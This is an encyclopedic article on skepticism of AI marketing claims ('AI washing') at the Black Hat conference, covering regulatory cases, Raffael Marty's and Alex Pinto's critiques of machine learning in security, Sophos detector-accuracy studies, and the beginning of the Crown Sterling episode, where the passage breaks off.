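# Skepticism of AI hype and "AI washing" at the Black Hat security conference

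## AI washing and how product claims reach Black Hat

Black Hat is a commercial series of computer security conferences that began in 1997. Its largest event, Black Hat USA, runs for most of a week each August at the Mandalay Bay convention center in Las Vegas. Researchers go there to present newly found flaws and attacks, companies go to sell defenses, and many attendees buy security products for their employers. For more than a decade, some speakers, attendees and visiting analysts have complained that vendors overstate what their artificial intelligence does.

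The complaint has had a name since at least July 18, 2017, when the advisory firm Gartner (2017) accused technology vendors of "AI washing". Gartner meant that they applied the AI label too freely, and it compared the habit to greenwashing, the exaggeration of a product's environmental merits. By its count more than 1,000 vendors described themselves as AI vendors or said that they used AI. Some accounts credit the term to the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2019, but Gartner's use is two years older. AI washing now means overstating the role or performance of AI in a product in order to sell it or raise money. (In 2026 journalists also began to use the phrase for employers who blame layoffs on AI, which is a separate matter.)

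AI hype is a looser term than AI washing. It means inflated expectations of AI in general, which can build up without anyone making a false claim. Hype makes AI washing profitable, but either can easily occur without the other. A vendor that sells a hand-written word filter as AI is AI washing even if real AI would do the job well, while one that describes its product honestly can still profit from customers who expect too much of it.

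### What the label can refer to

Most of what security vendors sold as AI before chatbots arrived was machine learning, which fits a model to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In supervised learning, the data is labeled. For example, a program trains on a million files that analysts have marked malicious or harmless and learns which features separate them. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabeled data, such as groups of computers that behave alike, so that a machine outside every group stands out. Deep learning can do either with neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations and need less human help in choosing features.

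Generative AI produces text, code or images, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent is a generative model that plans and takes actions through software tools, for instance by searching a log and then disconnecting a suspicious laptop from the network.

"Artificial intelligence" has no agreed definition. Gartner's 2017 definition covers systems that change their behavior without explicit programming, which excludes hand-written rules. But computer scientists called rule-based "expert systems" AI for decades, so a vendor who applies the label to a list of rules can usually cite a textbook in support.

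### Four kinds of overstatement

The simplest kind of AI washing is renaming. For example, a vendor relabels a mail filter as "AI-powered phishing defense" when it blocks messages that contain phrases from a list, or scores them with a statistical formula from the 1990s. Axios' *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) described the same practice across the technology industry, in products that ran on simple statistics or hidden human workers. Karow, in *AI Theater in Security*, a talk on how to judge security tools, lists both rule engines with an AI label and "rebranded classical ML". The label alone is more vague than false, but the vendor makes a false claim if it adds a checkable detail that is untrue, such as that the filter learns from each customer's mail when it does no learning.

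Language models also made it easy to sell a thin layer over another company's model. The vendor's software pastes a security alert into a prompt, sends it to the company that runs the model and displays the reply. This may well be useful, and the vendor can truthfully call it "powered by AI", but not "our own security model". Vendors can write a good deal of marketing without making the false claim or mentioning whose model it is. The omission matters to buyers because their alerts may be going to a third company and their own engineers could perhaps build the same thing.

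Assistance sold as autonomy is harder to identify, because a name like "AI analyst" doesn't specify which work the software does and which is left to people. A security operations center, the team that watches a company's alerts, might buy an "AI analyst" and get an assistant that summarizes each alert while a person still makes every decision. Montenegro (2025), in *Black Hat 2025, Def Con, And Others*, reported a consensus that August that agents augmented human analysts rather than replacing them. If a vendor states that its agent closes cases with no human involved, a customer can test that claim by counting the cases that a person had to work on.

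Other claims exaggerate what real AI achieves. Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners that look for weapons at the doors of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. According to the complaint, the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. The FTC mainly disputed how well the AI worked, not whether the scanners used it. Claims of this kind are the most likely to be strictly false, because "all weapons" and "70 percent" are specific enough to be wrong, unlike "next-generation".

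### Briefings, sponsored sessions and the Business Hall

How an attendee should judge such a claim depends a good deal on where at Black Hat she hears it. The conference's reputation rests on the Briefings, its research talks. Researchers submit proposals, and a review board of security professionals (24 in 2018) chooses among them. Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2018) promised that the board would review each submission for uniqueness, expertise and accuracy, and said that its members frequently ask researchers to clarify audacious claims. It barred submissions from marketing staff, disqualified product pitches and allowed the employer's logo on only two slides.

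They also ruled out "pay-for-play", so no company can buy a Briefing. In 2018 Black Hat paid speakers $1,000 per 50-minute talk, plus capped airfare and three hotel nights for one speaker, and reserved the right to take back the fee after "a blatant vendor pitch". SecTor, Black Hat's sister event in Toronto, has the same rule against paid Briefings.

More recent documents keep the principle and require more disclosure about conflicts of interest. Black Hat's *Submission Preparation Document* (2026), for its December 2026 London event, requires applicants to state whether their employer offers products related to the topic and, if so, how they will stay neutral. It also bars them from submitting text written by a language model. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher who has published advice for applicants, warns that reviewers are "allergic to pitches" and will suspect one whenever the subject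 relates to the speaker's employer. In *Cybersecurity peer review powers Black Hat* (Knight, 2026), Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, still described peer review as shaping the research stage.

The board's review is a real filter, but it relies mostly on written material. The board reads outlines and abstracts, and the best submissions come with code, a paper or a video demonstration. The rules don't require the board to repeat any experiments. Vendors' employees can speak, though the rules are meant to keep out sales pitches.

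A sponsored session can look much the same to the audience, but a company gets the slot by buying a sponsorship package. Black Hat's *Become a Sponsor* (2024) offers these sessions as a way to "broadcast widely to Business Hall attendees" and promises sponsors "exceptional visibility and credibility", but it mentions no review of what they will say. Vendors also pay for their booths in the Business Hall, the exhibition floor, where sales staff make claims in conversation and in demonstrations they have prepared themselves. The organizers regulate conduct there. GES's *Show Rules and Regulations* (2023), for instance, forbid sponsors to solicit business in the aisles. But visitors can count only on themselves to check whether a vendor's claims are true.

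A talk's location helps attendees tell whether it is sponsored. According to Black Hat's *Know Before You Go* (2024), the theaters for sponsored sessions were inside the Business Hall, apart from the Briefings. After the event, a company can advertise that it "presented at Black Hat" whether it gave a sponsored talk or a Briefing, and a reader who was not there cannot tell which it was. Attendees have sometimes objected on the spot, most famously to a sponsored cryptography talk by Crown Sterling in 2019.

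Black Hat's 2025 conference in Las Vegas had about as many paid talks as reviewed ones. Black Hat (2025) reported more than 100 Briefings, which are reviewed, and over 120 sponsored sessions, along with 20,000 verified attendees. Montenegro put the number of sponsors in the hall at roughly 400.

The proportions were similar in 2023, when Black Hat's figures for prospective sponsors showed 98 Briefings, more than 100 sponsored sessions, and an average of 6.2 hours spent in the Business Hall per attendee. For 2026, Black Hat announced over 100 Briefings and over 120 sponsored sessions (Black Hat, 2026). Attendance seems to have grown to more than 23,000, though that number comes from an automated news summary, ThreatCluster's *Black Hat USA 2026 Highlights AI Security Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (2026).

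### Why buyers struggle to check a claim

Some people in the industry think buyers are good enough at spotting exaggerated claims. Wayne Schepens, who runs a communications firm for the industry, told SC Media in March 2024 that there had been "definite cases of AI washing" before ChatGPT, but that early pushback had made most founders and marketing teams careful. In his experience, exaggerations come out before the sale because security buyers demand a proof of concept (a trial of the product on their own systems) and industry analysts also examine products.

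A trial shows whether the software runs, how much work it creates and how often it raises a false positive, an alarm about something harmless. It is much worse at showing what the product misses, because serious attacks are rare. If a company suffers one serious intrusion every two years and tries out a detector for 30 days, the chance that an intrusion falls within the trial is about 4 percent. In the other 96 percent of such trials, a product that did nothing would finish with no missed attacks and no false positives.

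A detector that raises few alarms may be working well or may be missing threats, and customers can't tell which from the alarm rate alone. In the Evolv case, somebody carried a seven-inch knife past one of the company's scanners and into a school in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. According to the FTC's complaint, officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate went to 50 percent. The low alarm rate before the stabbing had been little evidence of safety, since making any detector less sensitive reduces its alarms. A vendor who quotes only the false alarm rate or only the detection rate hasn't given customers enough information to judge the product.

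Careful buyers test products by staging their own attacks, but this takes skilled staff and covers only the attacks those staff think of. In Gartner's 2017 survey of 83 business and technology managers, more than half named a lack of staff skills as the top obstacle to adopting AI. The sample was small, but the result is believable.

Product claims are harder to check when the product is closed. The customer of a typical commercial detector cannot inspect the model or its data, and may never learn which test produced the percentage in the brochure. After the 2025 conference, ITSPmagazine's *Black Hat USA 2025* (2025) warned of "black-box automation" taking over security decisions just when AI had become the baseline for every product, and argued that buyers needed to define and measure success for themselves. Ben Bernstein, the head of the security startup Gutsy, advised SC Media's readers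 to ask for independent tests. This is the usual advice, and it is good if such a test exists and the vendor didn't design it.

### When AI washing breaks the law

American courts generally tolerate "puffery", praise too vague to prove or disprove, and calling a product "AI-powered" without saying more probably qualifies in most cases. A company takes on legal risk when it misleads investors or customers about something that matters to their decision, or when it advertises a level of performance without evidence.

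The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought some of the first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. SEC (2024) found that Delphia had claimed from 2019 to 2023 to use its clients' data in AI that picked investments, but did not have the capabilities it described. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, used the term "AI washing" in announcing the cases.

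Enforcement continued after the change of administration in 2025. That April, the SEC and federal prosecutors filed parallel actions against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had told investors that the app worked "like magic" through AI, but the authorities allege that contract workers were making the purchases (Leiva, 2025). In April 2026, prosecutors indicted two former executives of iLearningEngines, a self-described AI education company, on ten counts. The charges, described in Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), rest on alleged lies about the company's finances, so the case is AI washing only in a loose sense.

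The FTC handles cases about marketing to customers, which are closer to what happens on an exhibition floor. Its proposed settlement with Evolv bars the company from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy or test results and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. In August 2025 the agency finalized an order against the developer of a tool for detecting AI-written text. The developer had marketed the tool as 98 percent accurate without evidence to support that figure, according to Goodman and Metrey (2025) in *Hudson Cook Enforcement Alert*. DLA Piper (2026) counted three FTC cases over deceptive AI marketing between April 2025 and February 2026.

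The newest case ended on August 27, 2026, when the FTC finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms (FTC, 2026). They must pay a total of $930,000 for falsely claiming to offer advertisers an AI-powered "active listening" service. More cases may follow over what companies tell investors. In October, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*).

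Evolv is the only security company among these defendants, and it provides security for entrances rather than networks. No case has been brought against the kind of vendor that fills the Business Hall, which could mean that Schepens is right about the industry policing itself. It could also mean that people are much more likely to overlook an undetected network intrusion than a stabbing.

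## Raffael Marty's 2018 case against careless use of algorithms

### An earlier warning: "Secure Because Math"

Alex Pinto brought the complaint about AI washing to the Briefings in August 2014, when vendors were more likely to say "machine learning" or just "math". Pinto ran the MLSec Project, which tested machine learning on data from real companies. He called his talk "Secure Because Math" because he thought that was the reason vendors gave customers to trust them. "Most of the claims I am seeing are rebranded old techniques," he told Dark Reading (2014). He had spoken a year earlier to raise interest in machine learning, and now feared that bad marketing would discredit the field.

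In *Secure because Math*, Pinto (2014) compared a description of a 1993 research system with two vendors' advertisements from 2014 to show how old the techniques were. The 1993 system kept a statistical profile of each user and raised an alarm when someone departed from it. One of the 2014 products watched for employees' "deviations from standard behavior", and the other modeled "baseline behavior across users and machines". Pinto left the dates off his slides and asked the audience to guess the year. The comparison is good evidence that the idea was old but weaker evidence about the products, since a company could have improved an old method a good deal with 20 years of faster computers.

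Pinto objected on technical grounds to anomaly detection, in which software learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever lies far from it. He thought this worked well for a single, consistently measured variable, such as the load on a server. The method gets worse as the number of variables grows, because the distances between data points cluster around their average. If points are scattered at random in a square, a typical distance differs from the average by nearly half. In a space with 1,000 dimensions it differs by about 2 percent, so all the points are about equally far apart and an outlier is hard to spot.

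Network traffic has far more than 1,000 dimensions if software measures every kind of connection separately. For a company with 1,000 computers, Pinto multiplied the number of pairs of computers by the number of available ports (the numbers that direct traffic to particular programs) and by a few two-way distinctions. The result, 8 × 65,535 × (1,000² − 1,000), is about half a trillion. This overstates the difficulty because most of those combinations never occur on a real network, and Pinto agreed that discarding or combining variables helps. But he considered the general problem unsolved, despite the promises in marketing brochures.

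Even a real anomaly may not be an attack. A surge of traffic between a web server and its database could come from an intruder, or from a new developer trying out software on the wrong machines. Attackers can also generate misleading traffic while the software is learning, so that it treats their activity as normal. Pinto therefore preferred supervised learning, with features that cost an attacker money to change, such as where an address is on the internet. He too had an interest in the argument, because he was looking for companies to try his own models of this kind.

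Marty advised buyers to ask vendors what their machine learning is for, where its labels come from, how they protect the data from attackers, and who deals with the false positives.

### What Marty counted as AI

Raffael Marty made a broader version of the case at Black Hat on August 9, 2018, in a talk subtitled "Why Algorithms Are Dangerous". He was vice president of corporate strategy at Forcepoint, a security vendor. He had previously run security analytics at Sophos and worked at ArcSight and Splunk, so he was criticizing an industry he had helped to build. He had already given the talk in March at a Kaspersky conference in Cancún. Marty (2018) recalls in *Security Analyst Summit 2018 in Cancun* that it set off a discussion of AI on Twitter.

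In his Black Hat abstract, Marty complained that security companies went out of their way to say "machine learning" instead of "statistics". He wrote that they now had to claim AI "to be even part of the conversation", and called it "all baloney". If he was right about this pressure, it helps explain why AI washing spread, because a vendor who described a statistical product accurately would have struggled to get attention.

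In *AI & ML in Cybersecurity*, his slides for the talk, Marty (2018) defined AI as a program that goes beyond classifying things or computing a model's parameters and produces "novel knowledge that a security analyst finds insightful". He said no such program existed yet. He had gone further in Cancún, where he told the audience that "in no field do we have AI", according to Decipher's *Be Careful Using Machine Learning in Security*.

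Marty's verdict depends heavily on how he defines AI. A program that learns to recognize malware from a million files is AI by Gartner's 2017 definition but not by his, so a vendor could use the term in good faith and still fail his test. The test also depends on what an analyst already knows. If a simple clustering program found a server that everyone had forgotten, an analyst might well have considered that novel and insightful, even in 2018.

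Advances in AI have since made Marty's 2018 verdict outdated. For example, Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "LLM"* reports that in August 2025, the systems of seven teams in a US government contest found 54 new software vulnerabilities in four hours of computing. Marty's own view has changed too. In Security Boulevard's *AI SOC and SIEM Are Being Repriced* (2026), he describes AI as reshaping the security market, though he still doubts that the vendors with "the loudest AI messaging" will win.

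Even in 2018, Marty saw good uses for machine learning. The best on his list was malware classification. About 400,000 new samples appeared every day, and deep learning on millions of samples had caught more malware than older machine learning, with fewer false positives. He also accepted spam filtering and the scoring of suspicious internet addresses, for which he cited Pinto's project. Unsupervised learning could help analyze domain names and remove duplicates from lists of known threats. Decipher explains that the supervised methods worked for spam and malware because developers had millions of good and bad examples to train on.

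### Looking for attacks in network traffic

Marty's main illustration was finding attacks in a company's flow records, a task without such examples. A flow record lists which two computers communicated, when, through which ports, and how much data they sent, but not the content.

Marty pointed out that flow records lack the labels supervised learning needs, although their abundance makes deep learning tempting to companies. Analysts can't easily add labels, because a single record rarely shows whether the traffic was malicious. A large upload at 3 a.m. might be a theft or a backup, and deciding which takes context that the record lacks, such as what the computer is for.

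Researchers have tried to get around this by staging attacks on test networks, where they know the right labels. The resulting datasets became outdated, but Pinto found more than 300 papers from the first months of 2014 that still relied on two from the late 1990s. A critique published in 2000 had already shown that one of the two represented real networks poorly.

Marty concluded that supervised methods can't solve most security problems because labels and context are lacking. He gave no count to support "most", but the argument is sound for flow records. That leaves unsupervised learning, in this case clustering the traffic to find outliers. Marty divided this into five steps and showed how each could go wrong.

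The first step is to clean the data. Marty's sample contained traffic on port 70000, which cannot exist because port numbers stop at 65535. Some records also had the source and destination reversed. According to an attendee's notes, *BH18* (2018), data scientists who studied this traffic reported "attacks" at port 0, when people who knew networks could see that the data was faulty. Other cases are less obvious. In a post before the talk, Security Boulevard's *AI & ML in Cybersecurity*, Marty challenged readers to think of two explanations for traffic coming from port 80. It could be a web server's normal reply, or a request that the collecting software recorded backwards.

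Next, someone has to choose a distance function, the rule the software uses to calculate how similar two records are. Subtracting one port number from the other, the obvious rule for ports, gives absurd results. Ports 80 and 443 both carry web traffic, but they are 363 apart. Port 22 is for SSH, an encrypted way to log in to another computer, and it is only 1 away from port 23, which is for Telnet, an old unencrypted way that security teams try to get rid of. The software would therefore treat a switch from SSH to Telnet as trivial and a switch between two kinds of web traffic as 363 times larger.

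According to *BH18*, Marty said that such a program might flag port 443 as an outlier because it is "far" from port 80. Whether it does depends on the rest of the data, since a gap of 363 is small on a scale that runs to 65,535. Rescaling the numbers doesn't fix the ratio between the two distances, but an expert could fix it by grouping ports by purpose. Web addresses need similar care because software that counts differing characters would treat "example.com" and the impostor "examp1e.com" as nearly identical, while two pages on the same site may look far apart.

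The choice of clustering algorithm also matters, because different algorithms find different clusters in the same data. With k-means, a common algorithm, the analyst sets the number of clusters, and every point is assigned to one of them. DBSCAN groups points in dense regions and can leave isolated points out, so an analyst who knows the difference may prefer it for finding outliers.

Then come the algorithm's parameters. Marty ran a method called t-SNE on traffic from two types of machine, so a good result would have shown two groups. The method draws a map that tries to keep similar items close together. Its "perplexity" is roughly the number of neighbors it considers for each point, and "epsilon" controls how far it moves the points at each step. He showed three settings:

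| Perplexity | Epsilon | Marty's description of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | No clear separation |
| 3 | 19 | Three clusters instead of two |
| 93 | 19 | "What a mess" |

Marty could recognize these as failures because he already knew there were two types of machine. An analyst exploring an unfamiliar network wouldn't know that, and might believe the third cluster was real. The demonstration is a little unfair to t-SNE, because the method's developers suggest a perplexity between 5 and 50 and both of his values fall outside that range. He showed that bad settings can produce a misleading map, but not whether ordinary settings would have separated the machines.

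The last step is to interpret the map. Each dot is a device, the axes have no particular meaning, and the software doesn't label the clusters. One cluster might contain all the printers. A dot on its own might be a hacked laptop or the company's only backup server.

A misleading cluster map does little harm while an analyst is only exploring, but Marty says it "gets dangerous" when a company uses cluster membership to decide which devices may use the network. If the software produces a false third cluster and the company blocks it, some harmless machines lose their connections. If a hacked laptop lands in a trusted cluster, it keeps its access and the security team has a reason not to inspect it. Marty used the word "dangerous" in his title because, as he wrote in Security Boulevard, algorithms can create a false sense of security or even make a company less secure.

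Most of his advice follows from these failures. He says companies should define the problem before they pick an algorithm, compare the results of several algorithms and check those results visually. When the software has low confidence in a result, it should refer the decision to an expert.

### A belief network built with experts

Marty wanted software to start from what experts know, so he proposed using a belief network, a graph of linked events and their probabilities. When evidence arrives about one event, the software updates the probabilities of the events linked to it. In Marty's introductory example, someone sees wet grass, and the network calculates a 35.77 percent probability of rain.

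For the traffic problem, the central event is that a device has been compromised. Experts list observations that would make a compromise more or less likely, such as a connection to a newly registered domain or a sudden large upload. They also list innocent explanations, such as a recent operating system update, which makes a laptop's use of unfamiliar protocols less suspicious.

A network like this quickly becomes too large to fill in. *Apparatus and method for staged graph processing* (Erickson, Calvert and colleagues, 2019), a patent belonging to the startup Respond Software, gives the example of 20 yes-or-no facts and one yes-or-no conclusion. These have 2²¹ possible combinations, so a complete probability table would need 2,097,152 rows.

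Marty's solution was to add "grouping nodes", such as "suspicious protocol usage", between the observations and the conclusion. Suppose the 20 facts fall into five groups of four. Each group has 16 combinations of facts, and the five groups have 32 combinations among themselves, so the experts need to supply only 5 × 16 + 32 = 112 probabilities. However, the network can miss two facts in different groups that are alarming only in combination. Marty allowed extra links between observations, but each link adds probabilities to estimate.

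The updating itself uses Bayes' rule. One of Marty's groups concerns tunneling, which means hiding one kind of traffic inside another. Encrypted traffic on port 23 is a sign of it, because Telnet doesn't encrypt anything. The rule is:

P(tunneling | encrypted traffic) = P(encrypted traffic | tunneling) × P(tunneling) / P(encrypted traffic)

Marty put the probability of tunneling at 0.01 and the probability of encrypted traffic on port 23 at 0.01 as well. He gave no figure for how often a tunneling device would produce such traffic, so 0.3 is assumed here for illustration. By Bayes' theorem, a single observation of encrypted traffic on port 23 then raises the probability of tunneling from 1 percent to 30 percent (0.3 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.3).

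At the same rates, a company with 10,000 devices would have 100 that are tunneling, and 30 of those would send encrypted traffic through port 23. In total, 100 of the company's devices, tunneling or not, would send such traffic, so an analyst who checks all of them should find 30 that are tunneling.

To fill in the rest of the network, the developers ask experts about particular combinations. In one of Marty's examples, a device shows highly suspicious network behavior but appears in no threat intelligence, and the expert puts the probability of compromise at 0.3. Marty thought the greatest benefit was that people can inspect and verify the knowledge in the finished network, which they can't easily do with a deep neural network. He admitted that each problem needs its own graph and that a general one for network traffic is hard to build.

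### How well the case holds up

Marty's examples show convincingly that clustering goes wrong when the people using it don't understand the data, but they don't show that a belief network does better. He reported no test of both methods on the same attacks in the same traffic, so there are no detection rates or false positives to compare. He also demonstrated clustering with dirty data and poor settings, but the belief network with sensible experts and clean observations, even though bad data such as port 70000 would cause trouble for a belief network too.

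Expert estimates can also be wrong, and small errors matter when the probabilities are low. Marty let experts answer "very low" instead of 0.01. If an expert means 0.001 when she says "very low" for tunneling, the result falls from 30 percent to 3 percent. If she means 0.001 for the encrypted traffic instead, the formula gives an impossible probability of 300 percent. Good software can prevent such contradictions by calculating one estimate from the others, but it can't check whether the expert was right.

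Data could correct some of these errors, but Marty advised against using historical data to set the probabilities of observations, because it covers only situations that have already occurred. "History is not a predictor – but knowledge is," he told the audience. He separates history from knowledge too sharply, since experts also learn from past attacks. Erickson and colleagues describe a more sensible compromise, in which experts supply the starting probabilities and the software adjusts them as investigators determine which alerts were real.

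*Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a 2021 review by Musser and Garriott for a research center at Georgetown University, supports Pinto's point about rebranding better than Marty's claim that machine learning is "barely ever the solution". It concluded that machine learning can help defenders detect and sort attacks more accurately, but that many of the technologies elaborate on long-standing methods, according to the summary in Schneier on Security's *The Future of Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*.

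Marty also had commercial ties. Forcepoint competed for the same security budgets as the companies whose claims he called baloney, though he named no offenders and promoted no Forcepoint product in his slides. His link to Respond Software is more relevant to his argument. On the slide summarizing the lessons of belief networks, he thanked "Chris" at Respond for "all your help". The company's main product ran on a belief network, as its chief executive, Mike Armistead, explained in eWEEK's *Respond Software Launches Analyst Platform to Help Security Staff*.

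The most impressive figure in Marty's talk, a reduction of 600 million raw events to 100 incidents, also came from Respond. He listed it among the successes of unsupervised learning, although Armistead told eWEEK that the product was closer to an expert system than to traditional machine learning. Respond was therefore selling the method that Marty recommended, and he did not say how the reduction was measured.

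The figure is also less impressive than it sounds. Respond estimated that an analyst can process 75 events an hour, according to eWEEK. At that rate, 600 million events would keep 4,000 analysts busy for a year, so most of the events must have been routine records that nobody would have read. Like any low alarm count, the figure does not show how many real attacks the software discarded.

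## Checking claims by experiment and from the audience

### Testing a detector on unfamiliar data

Marty reported no detection rates, but two data scientists from the security vendor Sophos had presented measurements at the Briefings a year earlier. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, Sanders and Saxe (2017) studied how much a detector's apparent accuracy depends on the data its developers test it with. Hillary Sanders, who gave the talk, wrote in her slides that the accuracy security researchers claim is misleading and generally too optimistic. According to Naked Security's *Garbage in, garbage out* (2017), which Sophos published, she also called such figures "always wrong".

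Developers usually train a model on part of one large set of examples and measure its accuracy on the rest. Both parts come from the same source and were labeled in the same way, so the result may not hold for a customer's data, which may look quite different. Sheridan (2017) reported in *How Bad Data Alters Machine Learning Results* that nearly all published malware detection rates came from a single source of data.

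Sanders and Saxe tested a neural network that Sophos had built to recognize malicious web addresses from their text. It gives each address a score between 0 and 1. In Sanders's examples, Facebook's home page scored 0.02 and a fake PayPal login page scored 0.94. Sanders and Saxe trained separate copies of the network on three sets of 10 million addresses, almost all from January 2017, and tested them on addresses from February and March.

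| Source | Malicious addresses in training | Where the labels came from | Addresses in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a service that pools security vendors' verdicts | 400,000 | Malicious if five or more vendors flagged it, harmless if none did | 28,981,874 |
| Sophos's internal data | 400,000 | Sophos | 3,812,130 |
| Common Crawl, a web archive, and PhishTank, a list of phishing sites | 17,893 | Harmless if from Common Crawl, malicious if from PhishTank | 18,141,565 |

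They tested every model on all three sources and scored it by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model gives a random malicious address a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

The Sophos model did best by far on Sophos's own addresses but poorly on the other two sources. The Common Crawl model also did poorly on sources other than its own. The researchers had expected this because its training data contained so few malicious examples. The VirusTotal model was "dramatically better" at handling unfamiliar sources. Sanders and Saxe also trained a model on a mixture of one third of each training set. It came close to the best single-source model on every test and sometimes beat it. It had seen no more addresses in total, so the variety of the data must have helped.

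They also followed the models from January to May, because a detector's accuracy usually decays as attackers change their methods. The VirusTotal model normally had an AUC in the high 90s (out of 100) on VirusTotal's own addresses, but this time its AUC dropped sharply from February. Almost all of the drop came from one popular domain with many addresses. The vendors had reclassified it, so the model looked worse because the labels it was scored against had changed.

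The opposite happened to the Common Crawl model, which seemed very accurate in January because the researchers had run short of phishing addresses and tested it on some that it had trained on. They told readers to disregard the result, but a less careful vendor could have advertised it.

Even these tests may have been too easy, because Sanders and Saxe threw out the VirusTotal addresses that between one and four vendors had flagged, and those disputed cases are probably the hardest to classify. They also tested only Sophos's own network design and said that their results were specific to it. But buyers of any product can still ask the vendor whether its percentage comes from data that is newer than the training data and from a different source.

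### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can also overwhelm its users with false alarms even when its advertised figures are correct. Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, with a detector that catches 99 percent of malicious files and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 990 of the malicious files and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 percent of its 10,980 alarms are correct.

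The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of files that are malicious. In the VirusTotal and Sophos training sets, 4 percent of the addresses were malicious. If 4 percent of the company's files were malicious too, the same detector would raise 39,600 correct alarms and 9,600 false ones, so 80 percent of its alarms would be correct. A vendor could therefore honestly report 80 percent from its laboratory to a customer for whom only 9 percent of alarms will be correct.

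The claim "99 percent accurate" is even less useful. The detector in the example classifies 99 percent of the files correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help this customer, since even perfect detection would add only 10 correct alarms. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, a level Sanders and Saxe also used to compare their models, would help much more. There would be 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be correct.

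### Sophos finds another use for anomaly detection

Pinto had warned that anomaly detection would flag harmless events. In August 2025, two Sophos data scientists reported the same problem from their own work in a Briefing titled "Anomaly detection betrayed us, so we gave it a new job".

Gelman and Bergeron (2025) wrote in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25* that anomaly detection on command lines, the typed instructions that start programs, often had such high false-positive rates that it was "expensive and inefficient". Intruders and administrators use many of the same command lines, and an administrator's complicated script can easily look like an attack. Sophos collects about 50 million different command lines a day, so even a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean roughly 50,000 false alarms daily.

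They decided to use anomaly detection to collect training data for a supervised classifier instead. The harmless examples in such data are mostly common, simple commands, so classifiers tend to mistake rare and complicated ones for attacks. Anomaly detection is good at finding rare and complicated commands, and it doesn't matter for this purpose that most of them are harmless.

For each day of January 2025, the researchers ran three anomaly-detection algorithms and removed near-duplicates from the results. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, then labeled each remaining command as harmless or malicious. Human analysts checked a week of its work and found that nearly 100 percent of its "harmless" labels were right. The researchers ran this process on both the full 50 million commands a day and a cheaper sample of 4 million.

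They added the harmless commands to two existing training sets. The labels in the simple set came from text-matching rules, while the mature set also drew on customer investigations and other sources. Then they tested the classifiers on commands from the three weeks after the training period, and on a set that experts had labeled, partly from investigations of real incidents. The results, in AUC, were:

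| Training data | Next three weeks | Expert-labeled set |
|---|---|---|
| Mature set | 0.9979 | 0.6138 |
| Mature set + full data | 0.9990 | 0.8935 |
| Mature set + sample | 0.9988 | 0.8063 |
| Simple set | 0.9988 | 0.7072 |
| Simple set + full data | 0.9990 | 0.7689 |
| Simple set + sample | 0.9995 | 0.7077 |

The classifier trained only on the mature set is an example of what Sanders and Saxe had warned about. It was nearly perfect on commands from the following three weeks, but on the expert-labeled set it ranked a malicious command above a harmless one only 61 percent of the time. The gap may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose some of the expert-labeled commands by active learning, which usually selects cases that are difficult for a model to classify. However, they also said that this set closely resembled what their earlier models had faced in use.

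Adding the harmless anomalies helped the mature set most, by 28 points. The simple set gained 6 points from the full data and almost nothing from the sample, so other companies may not see a 28-point gain. Gelman and Bergeron also said that false positives fell significantly, but they published only AUC, which doesn't measure how many false alarms a security team would avoid.

The study supports the older criticism of anomaly detection, but it also shows a use for AI. Marty had argued in 2018 that security data lacked labels, and in this study a general-purpose language model supplied them cheaply.

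### Crown Sterling and "TIME AI"

Experiments like these are slow and rarely help a buyer choose between vendors. Both Sophos teams presented about six months after collecting their training data, and both tested only Sophos's own models. An audience can object to a specific company within minutes, as one did to Crown Sterling in 2019.

Crown Sterling, a startup in Newport Beach, California, had never been to Black Hat before. It paid $115,000 for a "gold" sponsorship, which included a booth and a sponsored session, according to Crown Sterling's *Complaint* (2019) in the lawsuit that followed. Its founder, Robert Grant, gave a talk called "The 2019 Discovery of Quasi-Prime Numbers: What Does This Mean for Encryption?" The talk was probably on August 8, the date given in press reports and in an earlier statement by Crown Sterling (2019). The complaint dates it to August 9, but also says that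 the main conference ended on August 8.

The company had just announced TIME AI, which it called "quantum AI encryption software". The fullest account of what the AI was supposed to do is a transcript of the promotional video, which a reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog posted there. The AI would compose music in real time, and the software would turn the music's variations into encryption keys. AI would also direct the keys as they changed a billion times per second, and the system would learn from any attack. When Gizmodo asked for a plain explanation, Grant called it "AI-driven" encryption that relied on "rapid oscillations" of mathematical constants (*‘Time AI’ Crypto Company Sues Black Hat*).

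None of this identified a model or a task on which its performance could be measured. It is unclear why the product needed AI, since ordinary computers can generate unpredictable keys without composing music. The case fits the definition of AI washing, but most critics focused on the mathematics, where Crown Sterling had published something they could check.

### The mathematical objections

Grant based the talk on a mathematics paper that did not involve AI. In *Accurate and Infinite Prime Prediction from Novel Quasi-Prime Analytical Methodology*, Grant and Ghannam (2019) claimed a new way of finding prime numbers. Primes matter to encryption because a public key in RSA, a widely used encryption method, contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who can work out the two primes can break the encryption.

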